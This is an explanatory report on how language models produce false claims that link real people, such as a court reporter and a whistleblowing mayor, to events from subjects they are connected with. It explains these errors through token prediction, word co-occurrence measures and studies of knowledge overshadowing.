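# Why Language Models Attach False Events to Real People Connected with the Subject

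## What these errors look like and the background needed to explain them

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They sometimes generate false claims about what a real person has done, and the invented event tends to fit what the person is known for. For example, a model might attribute a crime to someone who writes about crime, or a rival's famous paper to a scientist. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for any fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. There is no settled name for the narrower error of falsely attributing to a real person an event from a subject they are connected with, so this report calls it an *associated-event error*.

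Martin Bernklau, a journalist in the German town of Tübingen, spent decades reporting on trials at the local court. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how it would present the articles on his culture blog. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who exploited grieving women. Defendants in cases he had covered had done these things or been accused of them, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

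The false answers were detailed. One gave Bernklau's age as 54 and described him confessing in court, ashamed and remorseful. In a German television report, available in English on the video platform alugha, he reads out another that falsely described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker from a different town. The answers also included his real address, his telephone number and directions to his home. When he asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot's reply confirmed that he was a father and called it unfortunate that a man with such a past, which was fictitious, had a family. Microsoft got the false answers to disappear, but they returned about three days later.

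### Four more cases

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, once worked at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's reserve bank, where he exposed bribes paid to foreign officials. Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, describes ChatGPT output that falsely listed him among the people found guilty in the affair. Sands (2023), in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, reports two more false details from ChatGPT, a guilty plea and a prison sentence. Hood's lawyers say he was never charged. The Supreme Court of Victoria had commended his courage, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2024).

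Mark Walters hosts an American radio show about gun rights. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, who edits a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. Walters had nothing to do with that suit. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, reports that the summary falsely described him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, accused of embezzling its money. Riehl asked for the passage about Walters, then for the full text of the complaint. ChatGPT fabricated both, including the case number.

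Accounts of the Walters output differ in a way that will matter for classifying it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary of the court's ruling, ChatGPT misdescribed the real lawsuit. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by Walters's lawyers, describes a second, wholly fictitious lawsuit in which the foundation's founder was suing Walters. The sources also disagree about how close Walters was to the foundation. His brief denies any direct affiliation, while law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* lists him as its East Coast media spokesperson. On either account, he was well known in the small community around the foundation's work.

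Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who calls himself a "regular person" and has no public profile, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that when he asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

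Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran and businessman who teaches at an aeronautical university and markets himself as the Aerospace Professor. According to his complaint against Microsoft, a Bing search for his name produced a machine-written summary that first described his career correctly, then falsely added, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, received that prison sentence. He was a member of the "Portland Seven", which Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* describes as a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

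These cases show the variety of ways in which a true connection and a false event can be combined, but they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur. They reached the press because somebody noticed the error and complained. Bernklau and Holmen looked themselves up, Hood heard from his constituents, and Riehl knew enough about the lawsuit to suspect an error. False answers about people who never find out go unreported. The cases also involve systems from 2023 to 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

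### Five kinds of error

In the simplest associated-event error, the event never happened to anyone, but its subject is one the person is connected with. Walters is the obvious example if his brief has the facts right. He is a gun-rights broadcaster and the organisation in the false story is a gun-rights group, but there was no embezzlement and no such lawsuit. Browning describes another example involving the American law professor Jonathan Turley. When a colleague used ChatGPT to research cases of sexual harassment by professors, the output falsely accused Turley of harassing students on a trip to Alaska. The trip never took place, the output cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist, and it placed Turley at a university where he never taught.

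Bernklau entered a name, and the model attached a crime to it. In the Turley and Walters cases, Turley's colleague and Riehl asked about a subject, and the model filled the vacant role with the name of someone connected with that subject. The error can therefore start from either a name or a subject, and a person can become its victim even when nobody asked about them.

A swapped role is different because the event is real. A *role* is the part someone plays in an event, such as culprit, victim, witness or reporter. Hood did figure in the banknote bribery affair, and Bernklau did sit in those courtrooms, but the output gave each man the wrong role. This is a special case of the associated-event error, and arguably the worst, since a reader who checks will find news reports that mention the person and the scandal together.

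When a model merges two people's identities, each piece of its answer may be true of one of them. Jeffery Battle teaches aviation, and a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, went to prison. The answer was false because it presented them as the same man, largely by joining the two sentences with "However". The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations*, knew of no other site that connected the two men. The writer at The Decoder had seen another product, the search assistant Perplexity, mix up the biographies of people who share a name.

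Models also invent stories about unknown names. Holmen had no link to any crime, so the false story had no basis in his life. The privacy organisation noyb, which took up his case, searched newspaper archives and other sources for a real event behind the story and found none, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*.

In the remaining kind of error, the system repeats a false claim from a source instead of inventing one. In August 2026 Google's search and its knowledge panel, the box of facts beside the results, falsely announced the death of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026) traces this to vandals who had edited his Wikipedia page. The announcement still counts as a hallucination under the definition given above because it was false, even though a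 source supported it. Correcting the Wikipedia page removes the cause of this error, whereas in Holmen's case there was no page to correct.

Real cases do not fit neatly into one category. Browning, who sorts chatbot libels for legal purposes into hallucination, juxtaposition, misquotation and omission, says the same of his own categories. He gives Walters as an example because, if ChatGPT misdescribed the real lawsuit, it combined a true event with a false participant. Bernklau's case is a swapped role, but it also resembles merging, since the two ages and two home towns in the false answers look very much like details from several defendants' biographies attached to one man. Nobody has published a match between those details and particular defendants. Holmen's name cannot have been entirely unknown to the system, unless it got his home town right by luck. The system probably had some true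 information about him and generated the murder story around it.

### How a language model produces a sentence

All of these outputs came about in the same basic way, one small step at a time. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The system then picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones and often with some chance involved, appends it to the text, and starts again. This is *next-token prediction*. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

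P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". Each chosen token becomes part of the text on which the next choice depends. Riehl's request for the full complaint therefore did not test whether the first answer was true. The false summary was already part of the text the model was continuing, so a complaint that matched it was a likely continuation.

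The probabilities come from *pretraining*. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each point an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the penalty would have been smaller. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The model learns true things indirectly, because people write them down more consistently than any particular falsehood, and learning them improves its predictions.

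A pretrained model only continues documents. If it is given a question, it may respond with more questions, as if it were writing a quiz. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. This *fine-tuning* turns the model into an assistant and can also teach it *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

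A language model that reliably completes "The capital of Norway is" has information about Norway in its parameters, whether or not we call that knowledge. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, goes too far in concluding that language models "do not possess actual knowledge". But the same process also produces fluent text when the model lacks the information.

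For example, suppose X is a court reporter with no criminal record, whose name appears in hundreds of articles about trials in the model's training data. The numbers here are made up. After "X was", the model assigns most of the probability to harmless continuations such as "born" or "a", and 0.01 to "convicted". After "convicted", it assigns 0.9 to "of", and after that 0.3 to "fraud". The probability that the model continues "X was" with the false claim "convicted of fraud" is therefore 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0027, or about 3 in 1,000.

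Once the text reads "X was convicted of", whether because a user typed it or because the model happened to pick "convicted", crimes together take up almost all of the probability for what comes next. Fraud might have 0.3, assault 0.2 and manslaughter 0.1, with the rest spread over other crimes. The model predicts an offence because sentences that begin this way nearly always end with one. It doesn't look up X's criminal record, so there is no empty result to prevent the error, and hardly any article would have mentioned that X has no convictions. After "fraud", the model adds a court, a date and a prison term by the same process.

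The model might not have finished the sentence if what it had stored about X had made "convicted" even less likely after X's name, or if fine-tuning had taught it to break off and write that it has no record of a conviction.

### Stored knowledge, retrieved pages and the problem of proof

The example assumed that the model was answering from *stored knowledge*, meaning from its parameters alone. The parameters hold nothing from after the training text's cutoff date. According to Goldman, Riehl knew that the cutoff date for his version of ChatGPT was earlier than the filing of the lawsuit he was asking about.

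Many assistants therefore search the web first. The system sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the model's input. The model still writes its answer by predicting the next token. Retrieval gives the model better material, but it also introduces new sources of error. The page can be false, as Altman's was. The search can return pages about two different people, which probably happened with Jeffery Battle, since Bing's false summary linked to the Wikipedia article on a man with a similar name. Even when the pages are accurate and about the right person, the model can misstate who did what in them.

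An outsider usually cannot tell which of these happened. Thorne attributes the false answers about Bernklau to stored knowledge, on the theory that the court reports were in the training text and made words about crime the most likely to go with the name. But Thorne only presumes that the articles were there, because the makers of these models do not publish their training data. Bernd Korz, the head of alugha, points out in the television report that Copilot combined Bing's search results with ChatGPT, so the mix-up could have happened while Copilot was composing an answer from retrieved pages. Both explanations fit the false answers equally well. A later test suggests that Copilot's citations would not have settled the question either. When The Decoder asked about Bernklau after the story had broken, Copilot correctly described the accusations as false, but its citations included a video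 about the Nuremberg trials and one of a footballer singing the national anthem.

The origin of the false story about Holmen is also unclear, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. ChatGPT later stopped producing the story, and noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new access to web search, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. That would be consistent with a fault in stored knowledge that retrieved pages now mask, but it does not explain why the model produced a murder story in the first place.

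Browning reports that a later version of ChatGPT, built on GPT-4, correctly described Hood as the whistleblower, so training a model on the public record does not inevitably produce the false version. Only OpenAI could say whether the better answer came from a larger model, different training text or a targeted repair. To establish the cause of a single output, an investigator would need the exact model, the passages it retrieved and the text it trained on, and would have to change one of these at a time and run the question again. Companies can do this but complainants and journalists cannot, so the evidence about causes comes mostly from experiments on models that researchers can examine internally or question thousands of times.

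### Confidence and calibration

The word *confidence* has two meanings in those experiments. One is the probability that the model gives to its answer, which researchers read from the calculation described above. The other is the certainty expressed in the answer's wording, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "definitely". The two can differ. Copilot's false answers about Bernklau were emphatic, but nobody outside Microsoft knows what probabilities the model gave them.

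The probability of a word is also different from the probability of a fact. In the invented example, the model gave "fraud" a probability of 0.3 as the continuation of a sentence that already assumed a conviction. This doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that X committed fraud. A model could assign that probability even if all the information in its parameters indicated that X was innocent.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among all the claims it makes with confidence c, a share c is true. If it makes 1,000 claims about people at 90% confidence, about 900 of them should be true. If only 600 are true, the model is overconfident. A blanket warning, such as the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, is no substitute for calibration because it accompanies every answer and so doesn't help readers tell the true ones from the false.

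If a perfectly calibrated model makes a thousand claims about people with 90% confidence, 100 of them will still be false. Those errors can also be concentrated among obscure people without affecting the model's overall calibration. For example, if half the claims are about famous people and half are about obscure people, the model could be right 99% of the time about the first group and 81% about the second. Its average accuracy would still be exactly 90%, but 95 of the 100 false claims would be about obscure people.

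## How a name becomes associated with an event

Thorne's theory that court reports led the model to connect Bernklau's name with crime may well be right, but "connect" is vague. A model could learn from a court report that a name and a crime appear together, or learn who did what, and only the second would help it distinguish the reporter from the defendant.

### Associations and assertions

An *association* is a tendency of two things to appear together. It doesn't specify how they are related or which one acted on the other. An *assertion* is a claim that a specific relation holds between a subject and an object, and researchers usually write it as a triple (subject, relation, object). X, the court reporter from the invented example above, covered the trial of Y, a fraudster. The triples (X, reported on, the fraud) and (Y, committed, the fraud) are both true. Swapping the names makes both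 triples false but doesn't change how strongly each person is associated with the fraud.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested whether a model learns a fact or only that certain words appear together. They made up 20 pairs of facts about fictional places, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They fine-tuned some models on plain statements of each fact, in ten different wordings. They fine-tuned others on indirect passages, which assigned a colour to each of several cities and then stated the colour of Andoria's capital. The right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones did in these passages, so a model couldn't learn the fact from how often the names appeared together.

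The clearest test was a ratio of two probabilities:

P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the assertion should give a ratio well above 1. Models trained on plain statements gave a ratio close to 1, so they were about as likely to write "Copperton" after "is not" as after "is". They still strongly preferred Copperton to other cities, and they answered every simple question about the facts correctly. But Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, got only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions right, and only 38.8% of questions that required two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. After training on the roundabout passages, the same model got 98.8% of the multiple-choice questions and 92.5% of the two-fact questions right.

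So a model can appear to have learned a fact when it has learned little more than which words go together. If that happened with a real person, a correction could be as harmful as an accusation, because "X was not convicted of fraud" also puts X's name next to a fraud conviction. However, the experiment involved fine-tuning on a tiny set of facts. Pretraining data contains common facts in far more varied wordings, which Zhang, Li and Wu suggest may be why models learn them properly. The experiment shows that a model can associate words without learning the claim that connects them, and this is more likely to affect a person who appears only in one newspaper's court reports than a president.

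### Three ways to measure an association

The simplest measure is the *co-occurrence count*, the number of documents in which two names or terms both appear. The words don't have to be close together. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce, and *Jaccard overlap* is the share of documents containing either term that contain both:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

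Jaccard(x, y) = (documents with both) / (documents with at least one)

Suppose a local newspaper's archive holds 1,000 articles, of which 50 contain the word "fraud". X, the court reporter, appears in 40 articles, and 20 of those contain "fraud". If the name and the word were unrelated, we would expect both in 40 × 50 / 1,000 = 2 articles. They share ten times as many, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 10, or 3.32. Their Jaccard overlap is 20 / (40 + 50 − 20) = 0.29. Y, the fraudster, appears in five articles, all about fraud, and Z, a witness, appears in one.

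| Person (invented) | Articles naming the person | Of these, articles with "fraud" | PMI | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, the reporter | 40 | 20 | 3.32 | 0.29 |
| Y, the fraudster | 5 | 5 | 4.32 | 0.10 |
| Z, the witness | 1 | 1 | 4.32 | 0.02 |

The reporter is more closely associated with fraud than the man who committed it, by both count and Jaccard overlap. PMI ranks the fraudster above the reporter, but it also gives a witness mentioned once the same score as the fraudster. This weakness with rare words is well known. *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (2010) compared such measures on benchmark data and found that PMI performed poorly. One of the two best was Ochiai, an obscure measure that divides the shared count by the square root of the product of the two totals. Ochiai gives the reporter 0.45 and the fraudster 0.32 in the invented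 archive.

No formula will fix this. If the newspaper had swapped the roles in every article, so that Y covered the trials and X committed the fraud, every number in the table would be the same. A researcher's report that a false answer "co-occurred" with a person's name is evidence that the model had an opportunity to connect them, but not of what any document stated.

### Words that trigger a false answer

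These measures describe the training text. To explain a particular answer we also need to know which words in the prompt brought it on. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, extend PMI to this question. A *subsequence* is any selection of tokens from a text that keeps their order, with or without gaps. The association between a subsequence s of the prompt and a subsequence o of the output is

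Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears in the output | s appears in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output) ]

In one example, the open model Olmo was completing a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The correct answer was Elvis Crespo, but the model continued with Elton John, who was not born there. Adding a sentence stating that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, even more probable. The word "never" evidently did little to weaken the link.

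If the triggers act independently, their associations add up:

log P(o | the whole prompt) = log P(o) + the sum of Ψ(o, s) over all subsequences s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions fraud in 1% of its answers, X's name multiplies that probability by 6, and the name of X's town multiplies it by 3. With natural logarithms, Ψ is 1.79 for the name and 1.10 for the town. A prompt containing both would produce a mention of fraud with probability 0.01 × 6 × 3 = 0.18. The assumption of independence is doubtful here, because X's name and town mostly appear in the same articles, so adding their Ψ values partly counts the same evidence twice. But the example shows how a name and a town, which Bernklau typed, could together make such an answer much more likely than either would alone.

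On this account, a false answer appears when its triggers outweigh those of the true answer. If they outweigh them by a wide margin, the model will keep repeating the error. If both sets of triggers are weak, the choice is close to random and should vary between attempts.

To find the triggers of a false answer, Sun and colleagues made 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They calculated how strongly each token was associated with the false phrase across these variants, kept the 20 with the strongest association, tried adding every remaining token to each, and again kept the top 20. They repeated this until they had a subsequence of the length they wanted. Then they placed it among new words, some chosen by another language model and some random, and recorded how often the model produced the false phrase.

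The false answers came from *HALOGEN*, a set of 10,923 test prompts by Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025). With half of each prompt's tokens kept, the subsequences reproduced the false phrase 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 19.8% for the best older method of finding influential words. In Olmo, which has 7 billion parameters, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. For biographies, the new method reached only 29% in Llama and 17.3% in Olmo. That is still far better than the older methods, but even the best trigger usually failed to reproduce the false biographical detail.

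When asked to summarize a research paper from its web address, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly described a different, famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. Sun and colleagues traced this error to fragments of the address. GPT-4o still wrongly named the Adam paper when they put similar fragments after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

The prompt experiments give causal evidence, since the researchers changed the words and watched the answer change. The evidence from the training text is weaker. The researchers searched Olmo's public training corpus for documents containing each trigger and calculated what share also contained the false phrase. This share had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect, with how often the trigger reproduced the error. But a phrase that is common throughout the corpus will appear in many documents with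 any trigger, and the share doesn't correct for that as PMI would.

### When a common fact hides a rarer one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) studies competition between facts that share most of their wording. *Knowledge overshadowing* occurs when the more frequent fact suppresses the rarer one. For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the language model Qwen wrongly named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Only the word "African" distinguishes that question from a request for any famous machine-learning researcher. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrongly listed Jared Kaplan as an author of "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". Kaplan is the lead author of a different, much better-known paper on scaling laws.

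In their notation, two groups of statements have *shared tokens*. Each statement also has *distinctive tokens*, which are a for the common group and b for the rare one. The right outputs are Yₐ and Y_b. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the shared tokens with b but produces Yₐ. They measure it with two probabilities:

- RR, the recall rate, is the probability of Yₐ given the shared tokens and a, where it is correct.
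- HR, the hallucination rate, is the probability of Yₐ given the shared tokens and b, where it is false.

The relative hallucination rate is R = HR / RR. Dividing by RR matters because a model that hasn't learned even the common fact will seldom produce Yₐ, so a low HR alone doesn't show that the model is accurate.

If there are m statements of the common kind and n of the rare kind, their ratio is P = m/n. Zhang and colleagues found that, over the range they tested,

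R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to R.

Suppose a model is trained on true sentences that share the wording "At the fraud trial, … was the". In 100 of them, the gap holds a defendant's name and the next word is "defendant". In 10, it holds X's name and the next word is "reporter". The ratio P is therefore 10. With the made-up constants α = 0.3 and P_c = 1, and logarithms to base 10, R = 0.3 × log₁₀ 10 = 0.3. If the model completes the defendants' sentences correctly 90% of the time, it will falsely call X the defendant 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the time. If the ratio is 100 to 1, R rises to 0.6 and the rate of false completions to 54%.

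The law can't hold at every ratio, because with these constants R would exceed 1 beyond about 2,150 to 1, and the model would be more likely to write "defendant" after the reporter's name than after a defendant's. The law was fitted between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1, so we can't rely on it to predict what happens to a person with a dozen mentions among millions of sentences about criminals.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the law by training models on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens, at ratios of 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 to 1. This let them control exactly how often each "fact" appeared and ensure that none was false. R also rose as the shared wording grew longer relative to the distinctive part. The law then predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about invented events, with an average relative error of 8%. But these sentences were also made for the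 experiment. The researchers say they can't measure the ratio accurately in large, messy collections of real text, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate Bernklau's risk.

Overshadowing increased with model size, with R rising with the logarithm of size across models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger model compresses its training text more efficiently and, in doing so, absorbs rare facts into common patterns. Ravichander and colleagues, however, found that larger Llama models generally made fewer false claims than smaller ones on four of the six tasks where the model was supposed to answer. Both findings can be true, because a larger model may learn many more facts overall but more readily lose a rare fact that shares its wording with a common one. The law therefore does not show that larger models defame more people.

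If a rare fact is merely suppressed, it should be possible to recover it without further training. That is the purpose of CoDA, short for *Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge*. The method hides one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If hiding "African" barely changes them, the word is probably having too little effect. CoDA then scores each candidate answer y by

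log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt with the word hidden)

and chooses the highest, after excluding answers that were very improbable to begin with. Say that the full prompt gives Bengio 0.5 and an African researcher 0.1, and that hiding "African" changes these to 0.6 and 0.01. (These numbers are made up too.) Bengio's score is log(0.5/0.6), which is below zero, while the other researcher's is log(0.1/0.01), which is well above it. CoDA picks the African researcher, even though Bengio was five times as probable in the ordinary way.

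Zhang and colleagues tried CoDA on two older open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. Compared with always choosing the most probable token, it raised Llama's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% at completing proverbs with an unusual ending required by the prompt, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on passages in which the familiar answer had been replaced with another name. On the artificial overshadowing test, Mistral improved from 21.6% to 49.5%. These large gains are good evidence that the neglected words could still influence the answer, but most of the answers were still wrong. None of the tests involved false accusations. CoDA also needs a true alternative to recover, so it could help a model that has learned that X is a reporter, but not one that can produce only a murder story about a man like Holmen.

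A follow-up, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), looks for the same competition inside the model by tracing the paths information takes through its *attention heads*, the parts that carry it from earlier tokens to later ones.

The most direct evidence about people comes from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The paper opens with a question that asks a model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, has been associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Both men fit the record label, but Tong, Bai and colleagues suggest that the label is more strongly associated with Clapton in the model's training, and that this outweighed the "not".

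Researchers tested the role of frequency by continuing the training of three existing models on 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared four facts, and the researchers varied how much more often one of these facts appeared with one person than with the other. As the imbalance grew, all three models shifted their preference towards the person who had appeared with the fact more often. The same imbalance affected some models much more than others, with the effect rising from 0.013 to 0.564 on a logarithmic scale in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2. Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, the results are evidence that the imbalance caused the shift, which correlations with existing text can't provide.

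Tong and colleagues' other results give reason not to attribute every error to a strong association. When they had a model describe each of two people who shared an attribute, it mentioned the attribute much more often for one than for the other. This gap averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model had got wrong and 32 points for questions it had got right, so strong associations were about as common behind correct answers as behind false ones. But the clues in a question pointed to different people more often in the wrong cases (19.3% of pairs of clues) than in the right ones (13.7%). A full explanation of why a model called a reporter a criminal therefore has to show both that his name is associated with crime and why that association outweighed the information that he was the reporter.

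### Are wrong answers simply popular ones?

If association drives these errors in ordinary use, false answers should tend to be well-known names or names that often appear with the subject of the question. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, checked this with about 26,000 questions that asked for the director of a film, the performer of a song or the birthplace of a basketball player. They tested six models, including a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Because they couldn't see most of the training data, they measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the person or place, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

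In one study, about 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, and 20 to 40% co-occurred more often with the subject of the question. In the other models, the wrong answer was more popular in 44 to 79% of cases. It co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did in only 5 to 16% of cases for films and songs, and in 33 to 47% for basketball players.

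The popularity figures are weaker evidence than they seem because Ni and colleagues do not compare them with chance. A model that picked directors at random from the same list would name someone more popular than the true director about half the time. ChatGPT's wrong answers about films were mostly obscure people, with a median popularity of 5, compared with 21 for the correct answers. The basketball results fit the theory much better, with a median of 186 for wrong answers and 75 for correct ones. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct, so it was repeatedly naming the same well-known cities. But a sensible person forced to guess would do the same, because more players come from big cities.

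The co-occurrence rates of 5 to 16% are probably well above chance, since a random director would hardly ever share an article with the film, but they are still a small minority. In the open models, the median wrong answer about a film or song shared at most one Wikipedia article with the subject of the question. Most of these answers therefore probably didn't result from a large number of encyclopedia articles linking the two names, although other parts of the training data could have linked them.

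Ni and colleagues also measured confidence, defined as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, confidence rose with co-occurrence, with correlations of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs after controlling for popularity. The correlations were weaker in the open models, from 0.14 to 0.46. For basketball players, they were close to zero, between −0.10 and 0.04. The researchers attribute this to players and their home towns rarely appearing together, which leaves little variation to measure. They report only correlations and do not claim that popularity causes overconfidence.

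On questions about films and songs, a model tends to give a false answer with more confidence when that answer often appears with the person or thing in question. This is a problem for someone like Hood, whose name does appear in articles about the bribery affair. A reader can't rely on the model to sound uncertain when the false claim is most believable.

However, co-occurrence is usually a sign of truth. The median number of shared articles was 11 for Llama 3's correct answers about films and 0 for its wrong answers. Using only the number of shared articles, Ni and colleagues could separate right from wrong answers about films with an average accuracy of 88% across the six models, compared with 82% using the models' own confidence. A model that relies on words appearing together will be right most of the time, so training does little to discourage this.

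Counting words in a model's actual training text gives similarly mixed results. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often short word sequences from each question and answer occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train RedPajama, an open model. On general-knowledge questions, common wording in the question predicted fewer false answers, but only weakly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Very common answers were often false. Adding the counts to the model's own probabilities modestly improved the detection of false answers, with the largest gain on one of the three sets of questions. However, the study counted questions and answers separately, so it tests how common their wording is more than how often the two occur together.

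### False links between people who share no document

A stricter test looks for false claims about pairs of people whom the training text never connected. Ravichander and colleagues listed 400 notable people and formed 1,500 pairs whose lifetimes did not overlap. They asked 14 models to describe "the famous meeting" between the two people in each pair. One pair was Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models, Olmo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and searched large training corpora for documents containing both names, but rarely found any.

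So direct co-occurrence isn't necessary for a model to produce a false story about two real people. But the test has a weakness. Its question asserts that the meeting took place, so a model only has to continue from a false premise, as ChatGPT did when Riehl asked for the text of a nonexistent complaint against Walters. Olmo accepted the premise or failed to deny it 66% of the time and Alpaca, a small early chatbot, 87%, while GPT-4 almost never did. These are all older models, and the differences probably reflect how their makers fine-tuned them more than which names appeared together in their training text.

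Ravichander and colleagues also asked models whether any American senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain well-known college. The right answer was always no, but models often falsely named a senator. In an analysis of 500 cases from six models, the researchers found that the senator's correct education was often in the Llama models' training text, so missing information does not fully explain the errors. We would expect this pattern from overshadowing, because the state and the famous college in the question would outweigh a less familiar fact about the senator. Sun and colleagues also used the senator questions, and their triggers reproduced the false answers 42.9% of the time in the large Llama model, compared with at most 11.1% for older methods.

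The pattern may also arise because the model never learned a fact that was in the text, or learned it but failed to retrieve it. The search also used C4, a public web collection, as a substitute for the training data, because Meta has not published exactly what it trained the Llama models on. Models in the same study also made errors when summarising a text they had just received, so the presence of a correct fact in the training data does not guarantee that a model will use it.

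### Similarity without co-occurrence

A language model must be able to link a person to an event even when no document mentions both. The obvious candidate for the link is similarity, an idea much older than chatbots. Most possible pairs of words never occur even in an enormous collection of text, and a program that gave all of them a probability of zero would be useless. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* describes a way to estimate the probability of an unseen pair from words that behave similarly.

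Suppose X's name has never appeared with "embezzlement", but three other names appear in much the same contexts as X's. The program gives these names weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 according to how similar their contexts are to X's. If the probability of "embezzlement" is 0.02 for the first name, 0.10 for the second and zero for the third, the estimate for X is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04. (These numbers are also invented.) The second name might belong to a treasurer who went to prison. X then has a small probability of appearing in a sentence about embezzlement because X and the treasurer turn up in similar articles.

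Modern language models can generalise in a comparable way without using this formula. They represent each token as a long list of numbers called an *embedding*, and tokens with similar uses tend to get similar lists. When Sun and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of some tokens in Olmo, "Raymond" was close to "Robert" and "Geoffrey", while "born" was close to "died" and "before" to "after". This similarity is very useful for writing a plausible sentence, but it doesn't help a model decide whether a particular man was born or died, or whether he reported a crime or committed it. Similarly, a surname can suggest a nationality the person doesn't have.

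The Walters case is the best reason to think that similarity matters outside the laboratory. ChatGPT falsely described Walters as the gun-rights foundation's treasurer, although no training document could have linked him to the lawsuit, which by Goldman's account came after the model's cutoff date. Two explanations would produce the same output. His name may have appeared near the foundation's in the training text, which would make the error the result of a chain of ordinary co-occurrences, from Walters to the foundation and from the foundation to its treasurer. Or he may have resembled the sort of person who holds office in such a group, which would be similarity in the strict sense.

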